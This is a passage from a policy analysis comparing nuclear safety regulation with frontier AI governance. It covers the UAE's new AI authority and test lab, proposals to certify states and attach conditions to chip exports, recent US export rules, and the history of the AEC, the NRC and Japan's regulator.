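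FANR absorbed five radiation regulators. The AI authority instead took over the government's AI office, its digital government department, and a data office that never became fully operational, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The firm adds that businesses expect the authority to enforce the 2021 data protection law. Almost five years after that law, the government had still not issued the rules needed to apply it, and no body was clearly responsible for overseeing private companies. If the AI authority develops as slowly, many generations of models will be released and replaced before it can evaluate one.

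The UAE has a body that tests models, the National AI Test and Validation Lab, which opened in May 2026 under the country's Cyber Security Council. The lab checks for ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, data leaks, tampered weights and risky use of tools by agents. It awards a certification mark to models that pass, according to Open Innovation AI (2026), one of the two companies that set it up with the council. Developers can use the lab to show that their models meet national requirements before launch, but nothing in the announcement requires them to use it or bars them from launching a model that fails. Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience* also describes an evaluation before deployment, not a licence.

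The lab's independence is doubtful too. Open Innovation AI sells software for running AI systems as well as for testing them. The other company, Cisco, is also a partner in the campus where developers will train models. The IAEA asks a nuclear regulator's advisers to be independent of the operator, and a supplier to the industry would struggle to show that it is independent.

Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council probably has enough influence to halt a local project, but it is close to the developers. MBZUAI and the technology group G42 launched an earlier model, K2 Think, in September 2025. The council's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, called it an important step for the country, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifas contribution to advancing science and technology* (2025). Peng Xiao, the head of G42, sits on both the council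 and MBZUAI's board, as AAP's *MBZUAI and G42 Launch K2 Think* shows.

| Task | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | FANR | AI and Data Authority, with compliance duties stated for federal entities |
| Checking before use | FANR, by law | National AI Test and Validation Lab, for those who want its mark |
| Withholding permission | FANR | No body with an announced power to do so |
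| Promoting the technology | ENEC and the government | AI and Data Authority, Abu Dhabi's AI council, G42, MBZUAI |

The government controls the university, so it could still stop K2 Horizon's successor. But that would be the owner reversing its own decision, whereas at Barakah a separate body made the owner wait. In December 2026 the UAE adopted a law requiring people to review decisions that AI systems make for the federal government, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). The law is sensible for a state using AI, but it does not address the training or release of a frontier model.

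A paper from Dubai's school of government, MBRSG, proposes an AI safety institute for the UAE, arguing that the country is strong in cybersecurity and that rival AI powers trust it. One of the institute's aims would be to protect the country's investments in new technology, which is in some tension with telling investors to wait. The UAE could probably build a real regulator faster than most countries, since it has done so before. MBZUAI's model-building institute already employs researchers in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The state can evidently recruit AI experts, but it has so far put many of them to work building models.

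### How states could catch up

AI oversight has a great advantage over nuclear oversight because software costs almost nothing to copy. Once one institute writes a good test, every other institute can run it the next day, whereas nuclear inspectors must be trained one by one. The makers of the UAE's lab expect it to examine tens of thousands of agents a year by automating the work. Their forecast is optimistic because they are selling the system, but no nuclear regulator could attempt that pace. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI is also becoming a model for other countries.

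Small states could also share their evaluators. In the EU, a single AI Office examines the largest models on behalf of 27 countries. A group of newcomers could pay for one strong team and let each national regulator decide how to act on the team's findings. This would respect the IAEA's principle that a regulator may take outside advice but must make its own decisions. Each country would still need a few people who can question the team's work and who know how local hospitals, banks and ministries use the models.

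An international body could supply monitoring as a service, as the organisation behind the nuclear test ban treaty does in arms control. That organisation runs a worldwide network of listening stations and shares the data with its member states, including those with no seismologists of their own. An AI service could collect incident reports, repeat standard tests whenever a developer updates a model, and warn every regulator of problems it finds. Qiao and colleagues recommend several parts of such a service, including a common format for incident reports and cheap public tools that countries can maintain themselves. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) suggests borrowing the IAEA's approach to building nuclear safety capacity, which combines training, staff development, managing knowledge and sharing it through networks.

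Such a service could test a closed model only if the developer or its government gave it access, whereas a listening station can detect an explosion without the permission of the state that caused it. The service would therefore be most useful for models already on sale or free to download, and least useful for new models that a company has not yet released.

The most direct way to catch up is to give existing institutes the powers of a regulator. The campaign group ControlAI proposes this in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Data centres above a certain computing speed would also need a licence, as would anyone building an application on a licensed model. A safety board could order a model's shutdown. Using existing institutes would save years of recruitment because they already have technical staff. Türkiye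 similarly kept its experienced people by moving them from its old nuclear authority to the new one.

AISI says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. It now depends on their cooperation, and some might share less with a body that could refuse them a licence. A law could require them to share, but the institute would then need lawyers, inspectors and an appeals process as well as researchers.

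ControlAI's thresholds would also give a new regulator too much to do. The proposed threshold for data centres is 10¹⁷ operations a second, which 100 modern chips can reach. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need nearly eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. A new regulator would spend its first years processing licences for data centres that could not realistically train a frontier model. It would learn more by starting with the few clusters that can finish such a run within months, and lowering the threshold as its staff grew.

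## Who could hold states to the order in AI

No government or international body requires a state to have a competent AI regulator before it gets access to AI chips or foreign markets. The United States is best placed to impose this requirement, because its export controls reach the most advanced chips almost wherever companies sell them. So far it has used those controls mainly to keep computing power from Chinese companies.

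### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed design for such a condition in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, leaving companies and models to national regulators. To be certified, a state would need laws that met an agreed minimum standard and the capacity to enforce them. The capacity requirement matters most for a sequencing norm, since a government can pass a law in months but may need years to build a regulator. They borrow this approach from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body against money laundering, which checks both whether a country's rules exist and whether they achieve 11 defined outcomes.

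Members would have to agree on the standard, but Trager and colleagues sketch one with three kinds of licence. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to describe the training method, data and hardware to the regulator in advance. The developer would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and record of compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind, and would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed developers.

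The two numbers are consistent, since a data centre with 1,000 of the chips from the earlier illustration would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Both now look low for frontier AI because a cluster of 100,000 such chips would reach that total in about seven hours. The report anticipated that regulators would adjust the compute figure as training methods improved.

Members would put pressure on uncertified states by refusing AI products from those states and goods whose supply chains used AI from them. Members could also refuse to sell these states chips and models.

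### A state that starts without a regulator

Suppose a government with no AI regulator backs a national AI company that orders 100,000 chips. If the exporting states are members and have adopted the export ban, they refuse the order. The government then learns, before anyone has trained a model, that it needs a regulator, just as the IAEA would want a nuclear newcomer to learn this before building a reactor.

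The government now has to pass the licensing laws and set up a regulator. The IAIO could lend the government experts and, if asked, monitor the country's companies directly, but the state would still have to impose the penalties itself. A small country could therefore qualify without its own large testing team, but its officials would have to be free to act on the IAIO's findings against a company the government had backed.

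Next the IAIO assesses the state. A certificate would allow the chip sale but not guarantee it, because exporters could still refuse for other reasons, such as fear that the chips would end up in a rival country.

Only the export ban can keep a state to the right order, but if the government already has enough chips or finds a seller outside the scheme, its company can train the model anyway. The import ban takes effect only when the company tries to sell the model abroad or a foreign manufacturer wants to use it. By then the weights exist, and thieves may already have copied them. The import ban might deter a company that depends on foreign customers, but a programme meant for domestic use or national prestige has much less to lose.

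A certified state that later let its regulator decline could lose its certificate. It would keep the chips it had, much as a downgraded country's airlines keep their existing flights, but it could not buy the next generation.

The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could escape it by calling its programme military. The line between military and civilian use is already hard to draw. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) reports that large Gulf data centres were attacked in June 2026 on the grounds that they supported one side's military operations. Banks and transport in neighbouring countries lost service as a result.

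### Making members enforce the rule

Sanctions often fail because each government would like the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues offer a stronger version of their scheme, in which a state must have the trade bans in its own law to keep its certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, because a government that wanted to keep trading with an uncertified state would have to change its law and risk its own certificate.

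The stronger version would be harder to launch. It could also collapse, because if a few large markets left, others might follow. A chip ban would be especially fragile, since it could hardly last without the United States.

There is some evidence that trade penalties work. The proposal cites research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. Compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent of countries in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but the proposal acknowledges that changes in money laundering itself are hard to assess. It also notes that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite a huge rise in passengers. Much of that improvement must be due to better aircraft.

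Secrecy also makes international inspection of AI difficult, because an inspector who knew enough to set good standards for frontier models might also learn how to build them. Under the proposal, national regulators would therefore inspect the developers, and the IAIO would inspect the regulators. This would keep trade secrets within each country, but the IAIO would have to rely on the leading states' own accounts of their most advanced models.

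### What has become of the proposal

No state has founded an IAIO. The 2023 report called for a summit, followed within six months by agreement on the organisation's structure. A shorter version, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggested that a few major players could start without the rest.

In 2024 Belfield proposed a similar body, an International AI Agency, that would grow out of the AI summits and the network of safety institutes. It would first check whether companies had published what they had promised to, and might eventually inspect data centres. Belfield thought it would probably have to start without China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described international proposals for controlling compute as still conceptual or in early negotiation.

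The United Nations now has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel on AI, but neither certifies states. Stauffacher wants governments to negotiate a binding agreement in the Dialogue and the panel to review the agreement's threshold. The United States has meanwhile started its own AI framework, which Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Countries with little else in common will evidently join a framework led by the main supplier of AI technology.

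### Chips as the counterpart of reactors

By Belfield's count, fewer companies supply AI chips than controlled nuclear goods, so a chip seller that insists on a competent regulator has fewer rivals to lose the sale to. The chip companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them. If these five governments agreed on a condition, few buyers could avoid it.

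But AI suppliers must also want to impose the condition. Although there are more nuclear exporters than AI suppliers, the exporters agreed on safeguards against the spread of weapons, but not on safety regulators.

Chips are also useful as leverage because they age quickly. A state that wants to stay at the frontier has to buy again every few years, and the supplier could check the state's regulator each time. A reactor vendor has most of its influence before signing a single contract that covers decades.

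Belfield would use this leverage through a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III of the treaty forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states whose regulation of frontier AI the new agency had found adequate. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is this advanced, so ordinary trade in electronics could continue.

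The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. A registry would record who owns each advanced chip, beginning with reports from six companies.
2. Auditors would follow the chips from factory to data centre.
3. Manufacturers would build in security features, such as a way to verify a chip's location.
4. Members would withhold chips from states that stayed outside.

Because the refusal comes last, newcomers could keep buying for years without a regulator. Exporters could apply the condition to very large orders without waiting for new hardware, because they can recognise those orders from the paperwork.

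Belfield expects objections from large buyers that lack effective regulation of frontier AI, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Such an agreement would also encourage smuggling and attempts to build a separate chip industry, but Belfield replies that existing export controls already do both.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" adds a reward for poorer members, who could choose benefits such as subsidised access to models, help in adapting them, or cash. States outside could be refused large-scale cloud computing as well as chips. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members' compliance, and members would review one another. A state that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

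O'Keefe acknowledges that the plan works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds its own models, or wants to protect a national champion, may be too lenient. Reviewers under O'Keefe's plan could ask for an effectively independent regulator, as the IAEA does, but their reviews would do more good before the first large delivery of chips than after it.

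### What the United States asks of chip buyers

The Biden administration came closest to setting conditions for whole countries. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to give access to companies and destinations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". That would have been a promise of safeguards, which is much weaker than a check that a regulator is competent. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) urged the administration to keep some form of tiers and use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states".

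The deals that followed did not require a regulator. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that on 19 November 2025 the government approved chip sales to G42 in the UAE and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier illustration, 35,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight days, and GB300s are faster than that.

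The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It presents these as the companies' duties and does not mention an AI regulator in either country. The department did not publish the details, and the Middle East Institute, an American research centre, called the requirement a "vague mandate" and urged the government to make it public. There may be an unpublished condition about domestic oversight, but it would do little to establish a norm because other buyers could not know that they had to meet it.

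American think tanks have mostly discussed these sales as part of the competition for computing power. CNAS (2025) wanted safeguards to stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States, while the Middle East Institute (2026) wanted more data centres in the Gulf so that the United States and its partners could outscale China. A supplier with either aim has more reason to care where the chips are and who controls them than to delay a sale until the buyer's country can judge a safety case.

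In July 2026 the United States went further and opened the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence (Hawkins 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). The UAE's AI and Data Authority was then only a month old and had no announced licensing power. The simplest way to impose a condition about a regulator is to attach it to a licence, so by waiving licences the United States gave up some of its leverage over the UAE, the newcomer that Belfield had singled out.

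The conditions for China also concern the chips and their users. Since January 2026, the United States has considered sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must show, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply, that a third party in the United States has tested the chips, and that there are checks on customers and remote users.

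### The rule of 19 November 2026

The newest American rule extends the controls to rented computing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop buyers from getting round the chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Since the rule took effect on 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

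Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second scores

1,000 × 16 = 16,000

so the threshold corresponds to 750 such chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States thus examines Chinese customers' computing well below the scale of current frontier training.

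An operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading the work across data centres that it runs as one network. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporters report them. None of these countries can end the requirement by setting up an AI regulator, at least under the published reasons for it.

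The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) includes a policy that resembles certification, under which the US government will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The United States would then be judging a state's oversight and restricting access to both goods and chips as the penalty, as Trager and colleagues proposed, though for a different purpose.

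| US measure | Main conditions for companies | Condition for the state |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Safety and security safeguards | Safeguards, in return for better access |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Unpublished security and reporting requirements | None announced |
| Licences for China, January 2026 | Testing of chips, checks on customers and remote users | None announced |
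| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Licence for significant computing sold to Chinese and certain other companies | Must not tolerate evasion |

As in its nuclear agreement with the UAE, the United States has been strict about who may get the technology and has left safety regulation to the buyer. But the November rule shows that the United States can write a condition that depends on the customer's home country and covers rented computing. It could apply the same method to companies from any state without a competent AI regulator.

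### Rival suppliers, rented computing and open weights

A strict condition would work only while buyers had no other supplier. Belfield judged in 2024 that a separate Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away, but Ansari warns that the current concentration of production is coming to an end. If China could export enough good chips, a government that the United States refused could buy from China instead, as a nuclear newcomer can turn to another vendor. The Carnegie Endowment also warns that too much control would cut American companies off from foreign markets, which gives those companies a reason to lobby against conditions.

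New hardware will not solve this in time. Ansari examined 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and found that those most useful for checking a treaty were the least developed. Chips that securely count their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop, and getting enough of them into use would take about 4 more years. States could start a sequencing norm with simpler tools. Sales records show who is ordering a large cluster, and electricity use helps to reveal an undeclared one, though not what its chips are computing.

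Rented chips are harder to police, because a developer from a state without a regulator can rent them abroad and divide the work among several cloud companies, none of which sees the whole training run. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from data such as power use with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Cloud companies would also have to share information about customers, including those they had turned away. The licences that Trager and colleagues propose would help only if most countries with large data centres took part.

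Open weights weaken both trade bans. A state that cannot buy 100,000 chips can download a capable model and adapt it with a few hundred chips. Stauffacher adds that capable models increasingly run on local devices, away from the large data centres that inspectors can find. The chip ban would still slow a state trying to train frontier models, but open weights make exclusion less painful and so a weaker threat.

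An import ban has almost no effect on a model that is free to download. If the UAE were uncertified, members could stop MBZUAI from selling K2 Horizon in their markets, but the university gives the weights away. Members would have to forbid their own companies to use them, and then find out which ones had used them to write software or design a product. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to need further development.

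### Trade law and American policy

The certification proposal includes a legal defence of its trade bans. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements let states restrict trade to protect life and health if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protecting their own industries. States can also invoke essential security interests. Whether these agreements apply to AI at all is still debatable, but the authors assume that they do.

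A WTO panel would consider how important the aim was, how much the ban contributed to it, how much the ban restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a ban would probably pass if it followed an agreed international standard and reduced the danger. Their argument seems stronger for chips than for ordinary goods. Refusing to supply chips to an unregulated frontier cluster addresses the risk directly, whereas banning a car because its maker used an uncertified model to write the manual would restrict a lot of trade for almost no gain in safety. Trager and colleagues also say only that the exceptions can "arguably" cover bans based on how a product was made rather than on the product itself.

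The political obstacle is larger. The Trump administration opposes robust regulation of AI and wants other countries to adopt American technology. It would have to ask buyers to have a kind of regulator it does not want at home. Other governments would call that unfair, and the United States would find it harder to argue before the WTO that the condition was not arbitrary.

The other states in the chip supply chain are less able to act alone. ASML sells its machines to chip manufacturers, not to the states that want to train models, so the Dutch government is several steps removed from the final buyer. The EU could use access to its market as leverage, and it already makes foreign developers follow its AI rules to sell there. But those rules apply to the company and its model, so a developer can comply even if its own government has no regulator.

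A future American government could change course quickly, because the licensing system and its staff already exist. It could start by asking that buyers of very large clusters come from a country whose regulator can inspect the site and order the machines switched off. It would first have to bring back the licence requirement for the UAE.

### Access as part of the bargain

All these schemes depend on the power to withhold something. Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject binding duties unless the same agreement guarantees them access to AI. The paper cites a United Nations finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. These governments could see new duties as the leading countries pulling "up the ladder behind them".

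Stauffacher would limit the duties to loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply only to models that used at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and had capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. This approach follows the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for the banks whose failure could endanger the whole system and left other banks to national rules.

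In return, countries would get help adapting open models, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for models that anyone can use, such as Switzerland's Apertus. Stauffacher bases this bargain on the NPT, whose Article IV promises access to peaceful nuclear technology. Many countries in the Global South believe the nuclear powers never fully delivered that access, so Stauffacher warns that an AI agreement would need to provide access that was "real, funded, and early".

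The paper offers no evidence from negotiations. The NPT's history is also less clear-cut than this suggests, because nearly every state joined the treaty despite the complaints. A promise can be enough to get states to sign, but keeping their support for decades is harder. A further problem with AI is that states can already get capable open models without signing anything.

An unconditional guarantee of access to chips could also remove the leverage needed to make states set up a regulator first, because suppliers could no longer withhold the chips. Governments could avoid this by guaranteeing chips to every state whose regulator meets a published standard. Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia would then know what they had to do to buy chips, which is not clear from the current American rules. The IAIO's offer to monitor companies on a state's behalf would keep the standard achievable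 for smaller countries.

O'Keefe warns that a state might take the benefits and then leave, keeping any chips or weights it had received. Access to a model on someone else's computers is easier to withdraw, so an agreement could offer it to every member from the start, along with help adapting open models. The agreement could require a competent regulator only from states that wanted enough chips to train a frontier model themselves.

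## States that built first and regulated later

The countries that pioneered nuclear power did not meet the standard the IAEA now sets for newcomers. The United States had a licensing staff before companies built their first commercial reactors, but until 1975 it worked for the agency that promoted nuclear power. Japan kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until 2012, a year and a half after the Fukushima accident. The United States and Britain, both leaders in AI, are further from that standard with AI today than the pioneers were with nuclear power, because neither has a body whose approval a frontier model needs.

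### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly, mainly for weapons. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies. According to the regulator's own history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the country had no urgent need for the electricity, but the government feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. One AEC commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". The 1954 law required the AEC to keep making weapons, encourage a nuclear industry and protect the public from its hazards.

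The AEC quickly set up a regulatory staff, which wrote rules on radiation and on the qualifications of reactor operators. Companies needed a construction permit and later an operating licence, as they do in most newcomer states now. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviewed each application. But nobody had much experience with power reactors, so the AEC judged each design separately and let construction begin before it had settled every safety question. It also worried about regulating too much. In 1955 Willard Libby, a commissioner, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

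In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC granted the permit despite its advisory committee's reservations. Ten years later a loose metal plate blocked the reactor's coolant and part of the fuel melted, though the public was not harmed. The permit shows that the AEC could overrule its own safety advisers on a project it wanted to succeed, although the accident does not prove that their particular worries were right.

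A 1971 dispute over emergency cooling systems did more damage. These systems are supposed to stop a reactor from melting if it loses its coolant, but they had failed in small-scale tests. The AEC published interim requirements before its task force had finished studying the problem. According to Walker and Wellock, it acted hastily to protect public confidence and avoid licensing delays. The public hearings that followed took 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed.

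Walker and Wellock also credit the AEC's staff with imposing strict requirements that the industry opposed. In 1971, for example, the AEC proposed cutting the limit on radioactive releases from plants by a factor of about 100. Many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limit, which suggests that an agency with two conflicting jobs may be widely distrusted even when it regulates well.

### How Congress split the commission

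Soon after 1954, some people suggested separating the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, but the idea seemed premature while the industry was small. By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the split, according to the NRC's *Our History*. Critics wanted a regulator they could trust, while President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted one that would license plants faster.

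The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), presented the split of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as a response to growing criticism that there was a "basic conflict" between the agency's roles as promoter and regulator of nuclear power. The new regulator would be based on the AEC's regulatory division, so Congress did not have to build one from scratch. President Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

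In 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted. The United States had taken 20 years to separate promotion from regulation in law, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. This is not surprising, since the NRC had inherited the AEC's staff and rules.

*AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025) recommends the arrangement that Congress made in 1954 as a model for AI, arguing that clear, central federal rules helped American companies commercialise nuclear technology safely and lead the world. A single national licensing system probably did help the industry to grow. But the agency that ran it also promoted nuclear power, and it lost so much public trust that Congress abolished it. The case for central rules is therefore stronger than the case for letting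 the agency that promotes a technology enforce them.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

In 2001 Japan placed its main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), in the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulatory and promotional jobs. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission checked NISA's work, but it was small and could not give orders to operators.

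An IAEA team reviewed this system in 2007, judged that NISA was effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency, and suggested only that Japan make this independence clearer in law. In its first Milestones guide, published the same year, the IAEA asked newcomers to have an effectively independent regulator. Japan had also joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the 1990s, which obliged it to keep regulation separate from promotion. NISA remained part of the ministry after both the treaty and the review.

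In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and blamed it on collusion. It found that the regulator, NISA, and the operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk and did not force it to act.

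The commission also described how the Nuclear Safety Commission told operators that they need not plan for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification for not doing so. A separate government inquiry likewise called for an independent regulator. The commission's findings are better evidence than an organisation chart because they identify a known danger and the officials who failed to act on it. They don't prove that an independent regulator would have prevented the accident, but it would have had less reason to ignore the danger.

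Japan replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions. A year later no Japanese reactor was running, and none restarted until August 2015, after a review under stricter rules. Few regulators have turned down a finished reactor, but in November 2024 the authority refused to let the second reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

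The reform was expensive because Japan had to import fuel to replace the lost electricity while utilities rebuilt their defences and waited for approval. A newcomer that sets up a separate regulator before it has any plants avoids having to choose between running reactors it no longer trusts and shutting them all down.

### The dispute over the American regulator

The NRC was long considered the best nuclear regulator in the world, and many newcomers, including the UAE, borrowed its rules. Since 2025, former officials and Democrats in Congress have argued that President Trump is taking away its independence.

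In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House. NRC commissioners used to vote on such rules in public and explain their reasons. They now vote in a closed session, and the White House then has up to 90 days to review the rule (Michigan Public, 2025). If the White House and the NRC cannot agree, the president decides, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*.

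A second order, dated 23 May 2025, required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and 18 months for final ones. In March 2026, officials expected to meet the 23 November deadline for final rules, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The NRC must also decide on each application for a new plant within 18 months.

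Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, doubts that fixed deadlines address the real cause of delay. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight*, she says the NRC reviewed a reactor for a naval aircraft carrier in 18 months because the application was good and the Navy answered questions promptly. Kairos, a developer of small reactors, got its construction permit in about two years. Oklo, another developer, answered questions badly or not at all, and the NRC rejected its application after a few years. A deadline does no harm when the applicant is as prepared as the Navy, but with an applicant like Oklo it puts pressure on the regulator to approve a plant it does not understand, especially when the orders that set the deadline also aim to cut the regulator's staff.

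The Departments of Energy and Defense may approve reactors for their own purposes, and Trump's orders also told both to use that authority to deploy advanced designs quickly, some of them to power AI data centres. *A Sustainable Nuclear Future Requires Transparent Regulation* (Hanson, 2025) points out that the law has not changed and that a commercial plant still needs an NRC licence. But the Energy Department does not have to publish its reviews or let the public challenge them. Hanson, another former NRC chair, is a party to the dispute as well as an expert on it, because Trump removed him from the commission in June 2025.

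A new rule lets the NRC draw directly on those departments' earlier approvals when it reviews a commercial version of the same design. This resembles a newcomer's use of a reference plant, but the UAE relied on a regulator's reviews, whereas the Energy Department promotes nuclear power. The NRC has also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel the AEC overruled in 1956. The committee will now concentrate on new designs and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

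The NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, told Congress that the agency was not under attack (E&E News, *‘Not under attack’*). Some of the reforms are easy to defend. Contested licensing hearings often took years, and the NRC now aims to finish most of them in about a year, partly by starting them before its technical review is complete. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that the safety standards for a licence stay the same and that Congress had asked for faster procedures in a 2024 law. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* adds that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this is not necessarily a problem. Every regulator depends on politicians for its law, its budget and its leaders.

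However, a government can make a regulator faster without deciding its rules or dismissing its members. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that Trump had lawfully dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a legal cause. The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent that had protected members of independent agencies, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). If it covers the NRC, as seems likely, the board of the UAE's regulator now has better protection on paper than the NRC's commissioners, because the UAE Cabinet may remove board members only for reasons set out in law. Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) describes a limit of three commissioners from one party, but this protects little if a president can dismiss the others.

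None of this shows that American reactors have become less safe. Accidents are too rare to reveal a change within two years, and the NRC still has far more experts than any newcomer's regulator. But the changes weaken protections that the IAEA tells newcomers to establish, half a century after Congress separated the regulator from the promoters. Testing a regulator only once, before the first reactor, would not detect this kind of later weakening.

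AI is part of the reason for the hurry. In a report for the AI Now Institute, an American research group, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' demand for electricity and talk of an AI arms race are helping to justify looser nuclear rules and less independent regulators. The government had other motives, including energy exports and military needs. Fear of losing a race also shaped the AEC's priorities in the 1950s.

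### Who can stop a frontier model?

The leading AI powers have taken different routes, and none has a regulator like the one the IAEA expects before a reactor contract.

| | Approval before training | Testing before release | Power to stop a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal licence | A federal institute, by voluntary agreement | No AI regulator with a general power |
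| China | No general licence | Security assessment and registration for public services | Authorities can suspend a service |
| European Union | None | Developers must test the largest models; the Commission can run its own evaluations | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
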